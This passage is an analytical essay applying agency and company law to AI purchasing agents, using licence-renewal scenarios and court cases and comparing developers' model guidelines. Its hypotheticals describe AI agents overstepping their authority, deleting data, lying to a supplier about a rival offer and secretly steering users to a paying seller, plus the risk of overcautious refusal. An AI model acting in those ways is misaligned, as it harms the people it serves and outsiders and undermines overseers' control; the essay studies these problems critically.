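This distinction mattered in a case about the travel website Priceline. Customers named the price they would pay for a hotel room, and Priceline accepted or rejected the bid. It didn't tell them that it accepted a bid only when it could provide the room for less, and that it kept the difference. An agent who secretly profited from a principal's booking would breach the duty of loyalty, but a seller doesn't normally have to reveal its margin. The customers argued that Priceline was their travel agent, but they lost because they had no control over how it found them a room.

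A principal can consent to conduct that would otherwise be disloyal, but a vague contract clause is not enough. Under section 8.06 of the Restatement, the agent must seek consent in good faith, deal fairly and disclose the facts that would affect the principal's judgement. The consent must also cover either a specific act or a type of act that one could expect in the ordinary course of the relationship. Contract law is less strict, since an agreement can be valid even if one side withheld important facts. DeMott compares the Restatement's standard to the one for consent to an intentional wrong, where the victim must actually be willing for the act to happen.

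The company's $10,000 rule is a looser kind of consent, given in advance for a whole class of renewals. DeMott notes that such consent persists and can bind the principal to later deals it would by then prefer to avoid. If a human agent had made the renewal in version B, the company would probably have had to pay for the licence. But the rule isn't consent to disloyalty. A manager who renewed a useless licence in return for a gift couldn't defend herself by pointing out that it cost less than $10,000.

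### A valid power used for the wrong purpose

The buyer in the mule example arguably went beyond what the order meant. In other cases, the words plainly cover the action, all the conditions hold, and the only objection is to the reason for acting. English company law has a rule for such cases, which the UK Supreme Court applied in *Eclairs Group Ltd v JKX Oil & Gas plc* (2015).

JKX was a London-listed oil and gas company that operated mainly in Russia and Ukraine. In 2013 its directors believed that two shareholders, Eclairs and Glengary, were attempting a corporate raid, which means using a minority stake to gain control without paying a proper price. Eclairs held 27.55% of the shares and Glengary 11.45%. Eclairs had demanded a vote on removing two directors, including the chief executive, and urged shareholders to reject five of the board's resolutions at the annual meeting on 5 June.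 Eclairs had enough votes to block two of the five resolutions by itself.

UK law lets a public company ask who has an interest in its shares and whether those people have agreed to act together. JKX sent such questions to the two shareholders and people connected with them, who denied having any agreement with each other. Article 42 of JKX's constitution let the board suspend shares' voting rights if it didn't receive the information or had reasonable cause to believe the answers were false. On 30 May, six days before the meeting, the board suspended both shareholders' voting rights.

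The trial judge found that the board had reasonable cause to believe the answers were false, so it had satisfied the condition in article 42. Nobody disputed that the directors honestly wanted to help the company. But four of the seven who took part in the decision saw stopping the raiders from voting as a goal separate from getting the information. The judge therefore set the restrictions aside.

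The Court of Appeal disagreed by a majority. The majority reasoned that Article 42 allowed exactly what the board had done and did not limit the purposes for which the board could do it. The shareholders could also have ended the restrictions by telling the truth.

The UK Supreme Court unanimously restored the trial judge's decision. The Companies Act 2006 requires directors to "only exercise powers for the purposes for which they are conferred". This proper-purpose rule comes from a rule that courts had applied to trustees since the eighteenth century. Lord Sumption, who gave the main judgment, explained that it applies when someone acts within the terms of a power but for an improper reason, not when someone exceeds those terms. A court therefore has to look at the directors' state of mind.

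Article 42 didn't state its purpose, so Lord Sumption inferred one from how it worked. The board could impose restrictions only after someone had failed to answer properly, and the restrictions ended seven days after the company received the information. He concluded that the power existed to get answers, to protect the company and its shareholders from making decisions without them, and to punish people who withheld them. A restriction might also change the result of a vote, but the board couldn't impose one for that purpose.

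JKX's lawyer argued that once the shareholders had failed to answer, the board could use the restrictions in any way it honestly thought would benefit the company. Lord Sumption replied that this would let directors use the power even if they didn't care about the answers. The decision on the resolutions belonged to the shareholders, and the directors' good intentions didn't entitle them to control it.

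The same mistake is easy to make with the $10,000 rule. A price under the limit is a condition for renewing without approval, not a reason to renew. Suppose a human manager renews an unused licence in December so that her budget won't shrink the next year. Her account allows the renewal and the price is under the limit, but the company gave her this power to keep useful services running.

The justices did not settle how to treat a decision made for both proper and improper purposes. Lord Sumption, with whom Lord Hodge agreed, would have asked whether the directors would have made the same decision without the improper purpose. JKX's restrictions might have survived that test, because the trial judge thought it "virtually inevitable" that the directors would have imposed them anyway to get the information, but JKX had not made this argument at trial. The other three justices wanted to hear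 full argument before choosing a test.

Courts don't have to accept what directors say about their own reasons. Lord Sumption discussed an earlier case in which directors issued new shares and claimed their sole purpose was to raise money. The company did need money, but not critically, and it normally borrowed it. The trial judge concluded that the directors' main aim was to reduce the holdings of two shareholders who opposed a takeover. A court needs to know the circumstances and the alternatives to draw such a conclusion, and a bare list of the agent's actions won't show them.

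### A valid login used for the wrong purpose

The US Supreme Court's *Van Buren v. United States* (2021) also concerned someone who used a real power for a bad reason, but this time he won. In an FBI sting, Andrew Albo offered Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, about $5,000 to look up a licence plate in a police database, supposedly to find out whether a woman Albo had met was an undercover officer. Van Buren ran the search with his own valid login, although he had been trained not to use the database for personal purposes.

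Prosecutors charged Van Buren under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking. The Act makes it a crime to access a computer "without authorization" or to exceed authorised access. A person exceeds authorised access by using permitted access to obtain information that they are "not entitled so to obtain". A jury convicted Van Buren, and the trial court sentenced him to 18 months in prison.

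The Supreme Court reversed the conviction by six votes to three. Much of the argument was about the word "so". The government took it to cover the circumstances in which a person obtained the information, including any explicit limits on the purpose of access. On this reading, an employee could lawfully open a file to prepare for a meeting, then commit a crime by opening the same file to help with a job application to a competitor.

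Justice Barrett, writing for the majority, held that "so" refers only to the method the definition has already mentioned, using a computer the person may access. Van Buren was allowed to use his computer to obtain licence-plate records, so he hadn't exceeded his access, whatever his reason.

Barrett called this a "gates-up-or-down" test. A person either can or can't enter a system, and then either can or can't enter a particular part of it, such as a folder or database. The test treats outsiders who break in and insiders who enter forbidden areas alike. It also fits the Act's rules on compensation, which focus on technological harms such as damaged data. The Act's history also supported the test. The 1984 version covered people who used their access "for purposes to which such authorization does not extend", but Congress removed those words in 1986.

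Barrett added that the government's reading would make millions of people criminals. Many employers allow only business use of their computers, so an employee who read the news on one would be breaking federal law. Guilt could also depend on how an employer phrased its policy, because the government accepted that the Act covers improper access to information but not its later misuse. Breaking a ban on searching a database for private purposes would therefore violate the Act, while breaking a ban on using the results for private purposes would not, although both bans might be aimed at the same conduct.

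The majority left open whether only technical barriers count as gates, or whether limits in contracts and policies also count. The law professor Orin Kerr, who had urged the Court to consider only technical barriers, said in the ABA Journal's *Supreme Court takes a byte out of computer crime law* that the decision "doesn't answer everything". The open question could matter to a company that writes a limit on its AI agent into its policy but doesn't enforce it in the harness.

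Justice Thomas, joined by Chief Justice Roberts and Justice Alito, argued in dissent that whether someone is entitled to do something always depends on the circumstances. A valet may drive a customer's car to park it, but not for a joyride. An employee may pull the fire alarm when there is a fire, but not to delay a meeting. Likewise, under property law, someone with permission to enter a neighbour's land for one purpose trespasses by entering it for another. Thomas concluded that Van Buren had no right to make this search because he could search the database only for police work.

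Thomas also thought the majority's test would give strange results. Someone who deleted every file on a work computer minutes before resigning would be safe from the Act if there was some situation in which they could have deleted each file. But an employee who played solitaire would be a criminal if the employer banned all access to the games folder.

The majority didn't dispute that ordinary property law often works as Thomas described. It replied that Congress had not used the terms of property law in this definition, and had passed the Act partly because the older laws on theft and trespass were a poor fit for computer crime. This is a reasonable answer about the statute, but the valet in Thomas's example still acted wrongly.

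### Why the two rulings don't conflict

In *Eclairs*, the judges found that directors had not been faithful to the purpose for which they held a power, and the remedy was to cancel the restrictions. *Van Buren* was about whether a man had committed a federal crime with a maximum sentence of ten years. There is good reason to define such a crime narrowly, especially when almost everyone with an office job could otherwise commit it.

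The two statutes also treat purpose differently. The UK Parliament made it part of a director's duty, while the US Congress removed a reference to it from its computer-crime law.

The US Supreme Court didn't excuse Van Buren's conduct. Barrett wrote that he had plainly broken his department's policy. A private company's employee who sold a database search in the same way would breach at least two of the duties in the Restatement, even with a valid login, by taking a benefit from a third party and by using the employer's confidential information for personal ends.

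## Do these legal duties fit AI agents?

Strictly speaking, these duties don't fit AI agents. The 2006 Restatement states that a computer program can't be a principal or an agent at common law, and that programs are "at present" instruments of the people who use them. So the purchasing agent in version A doesn't breach a duty of loyalty when it renews a licence nobody wants, because it has no such duty.

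Some legal scholars still think agency law is worth borrowing from, because courts spent centuries on a problem that AI developers now face. It is less clear how much of that law works when nobody can pay, sue or shame the agent.

### Why a program can't be a legal agent

Agency starts with an agreement in which the agent consents to act under the principal's control. As Riedl and Desai note in *AI Agents and the Law* (2025), software never gives that consent. No one can make it pay for its mistakes, either. Suppose you tell an assistant to send a document by overnight mail for at most $100, and the assistant spends $150. If the extra spending was unauthorised, a human assistant would owe you $50, but an AI agent has no money to repay you.

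A legal agent doesn't have to be human. A company can be one, but it has assets and people who can agree to things on its behalf.

*Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025) finds an apparent consensus that AI agents can't be agents at common law, but points out two weaknesses in the Restatement's position. The words "at present" leave room for a different rule as technology advances, and the drafters cited only one supporting article and left out earlier scholars who disagreed. One of those scholars argued in 1997 that if a principal uses a computer as it would use a human agent, the law should treat the two alike. Others have replied that a relationship between a person and a bot would be unrecognisable as agency. A compromise is to treat agency as a matter of degree, so that the case for applying the law is stronger when the software is more autonomous.

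The legal scholar Simon Chesterman, whom Kolt quotes, thinks agency law becomes least useful at that end of the scale. A principal isn't liable for acts outside both the agent's actual authority and its apparent authority, which is the authority an outsider could reasonably infer from the principal's conduct. When a human agent goes that far, the outsider can sue the agent. If the same rule applied to an AI agent, the company could disown the act and the outsider would have nobody to sue. Treating the program as the company's tool avoids this, which is a good reason to keep the formal rule as it is.

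### What the scholars borrow

Kolt uses agency law as an "analytic lens" for describing what can go wrong with AI agents, and doesn't ask courts to apply it to software. In one example, a user tells an agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail web platform within a few months. The instruction doesn't specify which ways of making money are acceptable, when the agent should report back or ask for consent, or whether it may pass work to other agents.

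Kolt sorts such questions into four problems: unequal information, authority, loyalty and delegation to further agents. Because information is unequal, an employer can't be sure how competent a candidate is, and may later struggle to tell whether the work was done well. A company that puts an AI agent into a new setting has both difficulties. He observes that earlier work on incomplete contracts and AI, including Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield's, drew on economics but left out the common law of agency.

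Implied authority is the part of actual authority that the principal never spelled out. Riedl and Desai match it with value alignment in computer science, the effort to make an AI system act in line with human values. Both exist because nobody can list every acceptable action. In the mail example, suppose the document must arrive by 10 a.m., the postal service charges $75 and a courier charges $95. If the post has been unreliable lately, a sensible agent can pick the courier without asking.

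Training a model to follow instructions also makes it better at filling in what the user left out, but it doesn't always do so correctly. When a *Washington Post* journalist tried OpenAI's shopping agent, it bought a dozen eggs for $31.43, including taxes and fees. Riedl and Desai suggest that "buy eggs" normally implies "at the best price". But if bird flu has just pushed prices up, the agent also has to guess whether the user would rather pay more or go without.

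Riedl and Desai think computer science has given too little attention to two other parts of agency law: loyalty, and the position of third parties, who may need to know that they are dealing with an agent and whom it represents. Developers usually train models to be helpful, honest and harmless, but a model can meet the usual definitions of all three while quietly favouring its maker's business partners. Riedl and Desai want developers to include loyalty and disclosure in their definitions of honesty and harmlessness.

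In a later article, *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, Desai and Riedl (2026) argue against applying agency law directly to software. They treat the law as a list of harms to avoid, then look for engineering that would prevent them. One of their main answers is the application programming interface (API), the set of requests that a company's software accepts from other programs. A shop's API might let an agent only search, check a price and place an order. They consider such limits arguably stronger than the discipline the law imposes on a human agent.

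An API is better than a lawsuit at stopping an agent from doing something the shop never offered. But an API only limits which functions an agent can use, and the renewal in version A used one that the company had deliberately made available. An agent can also avoid APIs altogether. Kolt describes an early OpenAI agent, Operator, that typed, clicked and scrolled in a web browser as a person would. Besides APIs, Desai and Riedl want agents to explain their actions, so that users can prevent a mistake or correct it afterwards.

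### Pay, monitoring and punishment

Employers influence human agents by monitoring them, rewarding good work and punishing misconduct. Kolt argues that all three methods may work poorly on AI agents.

He objects to pay because a financial reward might not change how an AI agent goes about its task. That is plausible. Developers do change agents' behaviour with numerical rewards during training, but the company that deploys the agent rarely controls those rewards.

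An AI agent also lacks some of the temptations that the duty of loyalty guards against. It has no relatives whose goods it might favor, and a supplier cannot reward it with a holiday. But a supplier can still pay the company that runs the agent, and a user may find that harder to notice than a colleague's holiday.

Kolt argues that monitoring may fail because AI agents work at great speed and scale and can take surprising actions. Desai and Riedl reply that software could make monitoring easier than it is between people. The renewal example partly supports them. A harness can record every tool call and everything the model received as input, so the company could check whether the memo about the closed team was there when the agent renewed the licence, whereas it could not inspect a clerk's memory in that way.

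But a busy principal may not read the record until something has gone wrong. Kolt's worry is therefore more convincing about stopping harm as it happens than about working out later what happened.

His third objection is that it's unclear how anyone could fine or socially disgrace an AI agent. Courts can still penalise the companies behind it, and those companies can change or withdraw the agent. This can work better than punishing a person, because sacking one careless buyer may not change how a company's other buyers behave, whereas a correction to a model can reach every copy. However, a new fault can spread just as widely.

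The correction also depends on the provider wanting to make it. A provider has strong reason to fix an agent that wipes its customers' databases, but less reason to fix one that steers them towards a seller who pays the provider for the traffic.

### Whose agent is it?

Riedl and Desai give a hypothetical example of such steering. A user asks an agent to buy an item for less than $500. The agent finds it at $425 and at $450, and buys it at $450 because the company that runs the agent has a deal with that seller. The purchase meets the request as worded, but the user pays $25 more than necessary and may never learn that the cheaper offer existed. A human agent who did this would have breached the duty of loyalty.

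They distinguish this from the "errant tool problem", where an agent goes beyond what its user wanted, as the egg-buying agent did. The agent in the $450 purchase is doing what its deployer intended. Training it to follow instructions more closely might not help, because its deployer instructed it to favour the seller.

Up to four parties can influence a purchase like this:

- The provider trains the model and so affects what it does when its instructions run out.
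- The deployer can write standing instructions that the user never sees, and it chooses the tools.
- The maker of a tool controls what the tool returns. If a price-comparison tool leaves out the $425 offer, even a perfectly loyal model will pay too much.
- The user makes the request, usually knowing the least about what the others have done.

In the renewal example, the company is both the deployer and the user, so most of these interests coincide. They diverge when someone uses a free shopping assistant that earns commission from shops. A customer-service agent acts for the business that deploys it, and the person typing is the other party to the deal. That person may not realise this if the agent is friendly and offers to "help you find the best plan".

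Even for the shopping assistant, the law might not regard the user as a principal. The assistant buys on the user's behalf, but a common-law principal also controls the agent, and the deployer may have more control than the user. The customers who sued Priceline lost because they couldn't control how it found them a room. Users of a shopping assistant can give it detailed instructions, so they might have a better claim that the company behind it is their legal agent. The company could answer that it is just a shop with a good search function, and shops are free to promote what they like.

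Agency law allows one agent to act for two principals with opposing interests, but only if both give informed consent. A general line about commissions in the terms of service probably wouldn't secure that consent. The consent would be much more convincing if the agent showed the user both prices and the commission before buying. Deployers may be slow to adopt this, because it would also make the steering less profitable.

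Kolt argues that AI agents should be loyal to a wider set of social values and interests as well as to their users, because the agents' actions can harm third parties. Agency law already contains a limited version of this idea, since a principal can't authorise an agent to break the law.

Going much further would weaken the user's protection. DeMott describes an agent as an extension of the principal. An agent that owes loyalty to everyone can justify almost any choice by citing somebody's interests. The company behind the $450 purchase might claim that its commission keeps the service free for poorer users. A duty to put the user first, within the law, would be easier to check. Society could then protect outsiders through rules that bind the user as well.

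### Amazon v. Perplexity

The owner of a website may also want a say in what an agent does there. Perplexity, an AI company, makes a browser called Comet with an assistant that can shop in a user's Amazon account. Amazon forbids this even when the user allows it. On October 31, 2025, Amazon's lawyer demanded in *Demand to Cease and Desist* (Kaba, 2025) that Perplexity stop what he called covert intrusion into the store. Amazon sued in November, alleging among other things that Perplexity didn't disclose when Comet was shopping for a real person.

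This is close to Riedl and Desai's disclosure problem, in which a third party doesn't know who the principal is. Here, Amazon can see whose account is in use but can't easily tell whether a person or a program is clicking.

Amazon relied on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the statute in *Van Buren*. In a preliminary ruling in March 2026, a federal district court in California agreed that an agent may break the law if it keeps entering accounts after a website has banned it. Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026) notes that this applied even when the user had given the agent permission. The court issued an injunction against Perplexity. Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026) reports that the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, paused the injunction on the day it was due to take effect.

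On August 4, 2026, the Ninth Circuit threw out the injunction, for reasons McCarthy (2026) explains in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*. The Act applies to "whoever" accesses a computer, which means a person or an organisation. The assistant is "a tool, not a person", so it can't access anything in the legal sense. On the facts before the court, the user, not Perplexity, accessed Amazon through the user's own computer. Amazon was therefore unlikely to win under the Act or under California's computer-crime law, which also focuses on the person who accesses a computer or causes the access.

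The judges also applied the rule of lenity, under which courts read an unclear criminal statute in the defendant's favour. They worried that Amazon's theory could expose ordinary people to prosecution for using an agent.

The court decided who was accessing Amazon's store but did not decide whether a user's consent outweighs a website's ban. It limited the ruling to the meaning of "access" in this case and left open whether Perplexity could be liable for the assistant's actions in other contexts, such as under tort law. In a footnote, it added that Amazon could still regulate access through its terms of service for users.

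The result could also change with the facts. Eric Goldman, who teaches internet law and comments on the ruling in McCarthy's article, thinks the ruling gives courts reason to look closely at what an agent's provider does to help its users. If the provider does enough, a court may treat it as the one acting, though nobody knows yet how much is enough. Goldman compares this to a 2007 case in which Ticketmaster defeated a company whose software helped brokers grab tickets. The facts are unclear, but as he understands them, the brokers ran the software themselves, while the company relayed their purchase requests through many internet addresses to avoid blocks.

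On September 10, the Ninth Circuit refused Amazon's request to reconsider, so Comet could keep shopping (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). On September 21, Amazon filed an amended complaint that relied on contract law. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amazon also accused Perplexity of telling the appeals court something contradicted by evidence from Perplexity's own servers. That accusation could matter a great deal because the August ruling depended on the record the judges had. As of that filing, no court had reached a final decision on Amazon's claims.

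Amazon had begun blocking Muse, an AI assistant from Meta, the evening before. Amazon complained that Muse didn't identify itself while browsing and appeared to store customers' login details. Meta had already said Muse can use passwords without seeing them. Amazon compared such agents to food delivery apps, which it thinks should respect a restaurant's decision not to take part. It also objected that agents bypass the personalised parts of its shopping pages. Some customers may consider that an advantage, so the ban doesn't necessarily protect account holders.

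Amazon told shoppers who sent Muse to its site that an unauthorised agent's continued access violated conditions "to which our customers have agreed". A user can therefore give an agent permission to enter an account, and the agent can log in successfully, but the visit still puts the user in breach of a contract with the shop. If Amazon responded by closing the account, the user would lose far more than the agent's help was worth. A human assistant who knew about the ban would have a duty to mention it before logging in.

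## How should a permitted action that did harm be judged?

In version B of the renewal example, the company lost $9,600 on a licence nobody used, although the agent followed its rule and had no reason for doubt. The company now has to decide whether to change the agent, change the rule or accept the loss. That depends partly on what makes an action wrong. Some people consider any breach of the delegation wrong, even if it does no harm. Others judge an action by its results, or by whether the agent took proper care given what it knew.

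### Staying within the delegation

Zhang and colleagues hold that an agent does wrong whenever it exceeds its authority, so they fault Emily's agent for deleting worthless promotions. They describe the damage as "relational rather than material", and point out that people may have to answer at work for what their agents do. Section 8.09 of the Restatement likewise has no exception for unauthorised acts that turn out well.

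The best argument for this view is that a limit has to hold when the agent disagrees with it. If the agent may cross a limit whenever it expects to do some good, the limit stops only actions the agent already thought were bad.

Emergencies are the hardest cases for the rule that an agent should stay within its permissions. Suppose a company tells an agent to watch its backups and report any faults, but to change nothing. One night, a faulty script starts overwriting the only good copies, and nobody answers the agent's messages. The agent could pause the script, and anyone could restart it later. Few companies would want the agent to file a report and let the script run.

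A defender of the delegation standard can reply that the agent had actual authority to pause the script, because the company would obviously want that. I think most courts would sympathize with a human night watchman who did the same.

But the reply makes the limit depend on what the agent reasonably believes, and the same defense could apply to many agents that overreach, including the coding agent that searched for other credentials.

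The delegation standard also doesn't measure how serious a breach is. Zhang and colleagues give an unauthorised reaction to a pull request (a proposed change to shared code) as one example of a harmless breach. A company that treated this as seriously as a deleted database would soon stop using agents.

### Judging by results

According to Zhang and colleagues, most safety tests for agents look at consequences, such as whether an action damaged something or leaked private data. Economic models of delegation also score an agent by the principal's loss, but they average that loss over all possible outcomes, whereas a manager reviewing one renewal sees only the outcome that occurred.

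There is a good case for judging by results. The company used the agent to renew useful contracts, and it lost $9,600 in both version A and version B. A provider that is held responsible for every loss has a reason to look for faults that no rule anticipated. Judging by results also avoids having to work out what the model knew or intended.

A test based on results makes the judgment depend on luck. Suppose an agent at each of 20 companies frees disk space by deleting a folder it has never opened. At 19 companies the folder holds old logs, and at the other it holds the only copy of the customer records. Every agent made the same reckless decision, but the test would clear 19 of them.

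People find it hard to ignore luck even when they try. In *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation* (1988), Jonathan Baron and John Hershey asked participants to rate decisions such as a surgeon's choice to perform a risky operation. They rated the decision more highly when the patient survived, although the surgeon had the same information either way.

One could instead judge an action by the results the agent should have expected. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) similarly describes OpenAI's current approach to minimising harm as including attention to the "foreseeable consequences" of a model's actions. But what an agent could foresee depends on what it knew and what it could easily have found out, so this test is close to asking whether the agent took care.

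### Judging by care

Section 8.08 of the Restatement requires an agent to act with the care, competence and diligence that agents normally exercise in similar circumstances. An agent with special skills has to use them, and one that claims special skills has to meet the standard of people who have them. An agreement with the principal can change this duty.

It is unclear what counts as normal care for an AI agent, because there is no settled custom to compare it with. A human buyer's habits are a poor guide, since few people would search the staff directory before every small renewal, but software can do it in a second.

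#### Why courts avoid hindsight

Company law gives directors more protection than section 8.08 gives an ordinary agent. Under the business judgment rule, US courts presume that directors informed themselves, acted in good faith and honestly believed that their decision served the company. Someone who challenges the decision has to overcome that presumption, and a bad result isn't enough to do so. The rule doesn't protect a director who had a personal stake in the deal.

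Judge Ralph Winter explained the reasons in *Joy v. North* (1982), a US federal appeals court decision. Directors often have to decide quickly on incomplete information, and a court can't easily reconstruct the situation years later, when a sensible risk may look like a wild guess. Shareholders also benefit from some risky decisions, so they would lose out if fear of lawsuits made directors too cautious.

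The worry about caution applies to AI agents too. A developer that penalised an agent for every bad outcome might end up with one that refused much of its work. However, Winter's argument relied partly on shareholders' ability to spread their money across many companies. A small firm with one customer database can't spread its risk that way, so it may prefer a much more cautious agent.

The rule protects only directors who inform themselves before deciding. In *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985), the directors of a company called Trans Union had approved its sale after a meeting of about two hours, relying mainly on a 20-minute talk by the chief executive. They hadn't read the agreement. The sale price was nearly 50% above the market price and nobody accused them of bad faith, but the Delaware Supreme Court held that they had been grossly negligent.

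#### How much checking is enough

Another American judge, Learned Hand, put a rough formula on care in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose and sank while its attendant was away. In his formula, failing to take a precaution is careless if

$$B < P \times L,$$

where $B$ is the burden of the precaution, $P$ is the probability of the harm and $L$ is the size of the loss. This comes from accident law, not agency law, but it helps with the question of when an agent should check.

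Suppose asking a manager costs the company $50 in time and interruption, and the answer would settle whether anyone needs the $9,600 licence. Asking is worthwhile if the chance that the licence is unused exceeds 50/9,600, or about 1 in 190. If searching the staff directory costs five cents and would be equally reliable, the search is worthwhile at any chance above about 1 in 190,000.

With these figures, the agent in version B could reasonably decide not to bother a manager, but it would struggle to justify not searching the directory. In version A, the memo made it nearly certain that the licence was unused, so even a disruptive question would have been worth asking.

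The formula treats each question separately, so it understates the downside of asking. A manager who gets 40 questions a day may start approving them unread.

#### Careful decisions that add up to a large loss

The care standard works least well when many copies of an agent repeat the same error. Suppose a provider's purchasing agent works for 5,000 companies, and at each one it renews an unneeded $9,600 licence that it has no reason to question. Each renewal meets the standard, but together they waste $48 million.

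A defender of the standard can also apply it to the provider. A provider that sees the pattern, or would see it if it looked, should add a directory search to the agent's routine. This seems right to me, but it does nothing for companies that lost money before anyone could have noticed the pattern.

### What changes the verdict

Whether the agent had notice of the facts often matters most, and it is the only difference between versions A and B. If the harness had dropped the memo from a long session, the model in version A would have been in the same position as in version B, but the company could still fairly blame whoever designed a harness that discards such memos.

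It also matters whether someone can undo the action. If the licence came with a 14-day right to cancel, the company might lose only a few minutes to the renewal in version B. Emily's agent did less damage by archiving threads than by deleting emails, even though she had asked for neither.

One drawback of asking is the delay it can cause. An agent that can get an answer in five minutes has little excuse for guessing about a contract that expires in several hours. It has a better excuse if the contract expires in one minute, provided the company left that decision to it.

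Sometimes a permitted action benefits the principal but harms an outsider. Suppose the purchasing agent tells a small supplier that a rival has offered a lower price, when no rival exists, and the supplier cuts its price by $2,000. This would count as a success under a test based only on the company's money.

The company might not keep its gain. Under section 7.07 of the American Law Institute's Restatement, an employer is liable for wrongs that its employees commit within the scope of their employment. An act falls outside that scope if it is part of an independent course of conduct that the employee didn't intend to serve any purpose of the employer. If a human buyer had told this lie, the intent to save the company money would therefore have made it easier to hold the company liable. Even if the law treated an AI agent differently, the supplier would still have lost $2,000 because of the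 lie.

### The three renewals again

| Version | Delegation | Results | Care |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: unused $9,600 licence, memo read | Wrong, the memo had ended the agent's authority | Wrong, the company lost $9,600 | Wrong, the agent disregarded the memo |
| B: same licence, no memo | Not wrong | Wrong, the company lost $9,600 | Not wrong, unless an easy check would have revealed the closure |
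| C: useful $10,400 contract, discount about to expire | Wrong, the price was over the limit | Right, the company saved money | Wrong if the agent could have asked in time |

Version A fails every test, so the company can correct the agent without settling which standard is best. In version B, the company shouldn't punish the agent for a sensible decision, but because the decision did harm, it should still find out why the memo didn't reach the agent.

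Suppose the agent in version C tried to reach a manager, got no answer and weighed the discount sensibly. It took care, but it still had no authority. The Restatement rightly treats acting with care and acting within authority as separate duties. Otherwise, an agent could justify exceeding any limit by deliberating carefully first.

The company can still choose to keep the contract. In agency law this is ratification, in which a principal adopts an unauthorised act and makes it as legally effective as if the agent had had authority. The principal can ratify in words or by conduct, such as knowingly keeping the benefits. It has to accept the whole transaction, so the company couldn't keep the discount and reject the two-year term. A principal that didn't know the important facts generally isn't bound by a ratification.

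Ratification normally also excuses a human agent, but not if the principal ratified only to avoid a loss. A company might keep a bad contract because cancelling would cost even more, without forgiving the agent who signed it.

Ratification doesn't prove that the agent decided well, because the company approved the contract after learning how it turned out, and the agent had to decide before that. Repeated approval can also loosen the limit. If the company keeps accepting renewals above $10,000 without comment, a human agent could reasonably start to believe that the company wants them. The company can prevent this by keeping the contract and telling the agent to ask next time.

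### What developers tell their models

Developers have to turn these ideas into instructions before anything goes wrong. Under the October 2025 edition of OpenAI's Model Spec (OpenAI, 2025), an assistant and its user should agree on a "scope of autonomy" that covers which sub-goals the assistant may pursue, what it may spend or disturb, and when it must stop to ask. The assistant must not leave that scope without approval, even if doing so appears best for the user.

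In one example, a user asks an assistant to book everything for a business trip to London. Before booking anything, the assistant confirms the dates, the area for the hotel and a total budget of $4,000, so that it doesn't have to ask about each booking separately.

Under the same edition, the assistant was supposed to limit side effects within the agreed scope, especially those that are hard to reverse, for example by backing up files first or doing a trial run. In another example, a user asks the assistant to unsubscribe from unread newsletters and delete old promotional emails. A good assistant offers to show the list of newsletters first and to archive the emails rather than delete them. The user has expressly permitted the deletions, but the assistant checks anyway because a mistake would be hard to fix.

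OpenAI revised the Model Spec on October 29, 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need good judgement in situations their instructions don't address, while remaining faithful to human intent and oversight. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) found the old and new editions similar in philosophy. The new one has a longer discussion of following both the letter and the spirit of instructions. It also tells the model not to get around a prohibition by delegating the forbidden act or doing it indirectly.

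The rule on side effects moved from the "root" level, which nobody can override, to the "user" level, which users can explicitly override. Mowshowitz regrets the change, though he reports an assessment by Anthropic's Claude Opus that it makes no practical difference because of what users could already do. His main criticism is that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so help little with difficult cases. Version C would be a better example than most because the agent must weigh a real benefit against the limit.

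Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, relies more on judgement. Mowshowitz contrasts its emphasis on character and virtue with OpenAI's rules of action. Under the constitution, Claude should behave as a conscientious professional would, which includes staying within the scope of what people have asked and authorised it to do. If a course of action seems mistaken, Claude should say so but respect the principal's decision. On long tasks, it should look for ways to keep working without constant questions, such as by making its choices easy to reverse, and should take special care before doing anything destructive.

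Microsoft published a draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct in September 2026. Its guiding idea is that "people matter more than AI", according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Microsoft publishes AI code of conduct* (2026). THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026) reports that the draft ranks human control above finishing a task, and that a model must fail a task rather than work around a rule. Anthropic's constitution similarly states that it is better for a model to report that it can't do a task as specified than to subvert a safeguard.

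All three documents give reasons against the renewal in version C. Microsoft's preference for failure is the clearest reason, though following it would cost the company its discount. It gives much less guidance on version A, where no rule blocked the agent and it completed its task. To avoid the renewal in version A, the agent would have had to notice that the task no longer made sense, which is closer to what OpenAI means by the spirit of an instruction and what Anthropic means by professional judgement.

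These documents describe what developers want, and models don't always comply. OpenAI has admitted that its models in public use "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec" (Cornelißen, 2026, *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern*). Microsoft's draft is further from being used, since the company intends it to guide models from 2027 (Revell, 2026, *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*).

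### Does judging the principal's interests make an agent paternalistic?

An agent that looks beyond its instructions may start to overrule them. Suppose the company in version A knows that the team has closed but wants to keep the licence for another year, because auditors may ask for the team's old records. An agent that read the memo and cancelled the licence to protect the company would be overruling a decision the company had made for good reasons.

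This would be worse coming from a widely used model than from one bossy employee. In *Our approach to the Model Spec*, OpenAI argues that training models to choose which instructions to obey based on its view of what is good for society would mean deciding moral questions on a very broad scale. The same concern applies to a model's view of what is good for its user. That view comes largely from training, so one company's opinions about prudent spending could restrict millions of people.

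The usual reply is that an AI agent can speak up and leave the decision to the principal, as the law expects a human agent to do. In the licence case it could write, "This team closed in May. Do you still want to renew?" The 2026 Model Spec takes this approach in a passage quoted by Mowshowitz. If a user might later regret an angry email, the model can say so, but it shouldn't treat its prediction of the user's eventual view as "a decision the user has already made".

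This answers most of the objection. If the agent asks unnecessarily, the company loses a minute, whereas a wrong cancellation could lose the records. But questions can also pressure people. An agent that repeatedly questions only the purchases it dislikes may get its way because the user is tired of arguing. It should normally ask once, give its reason and accept the answer.

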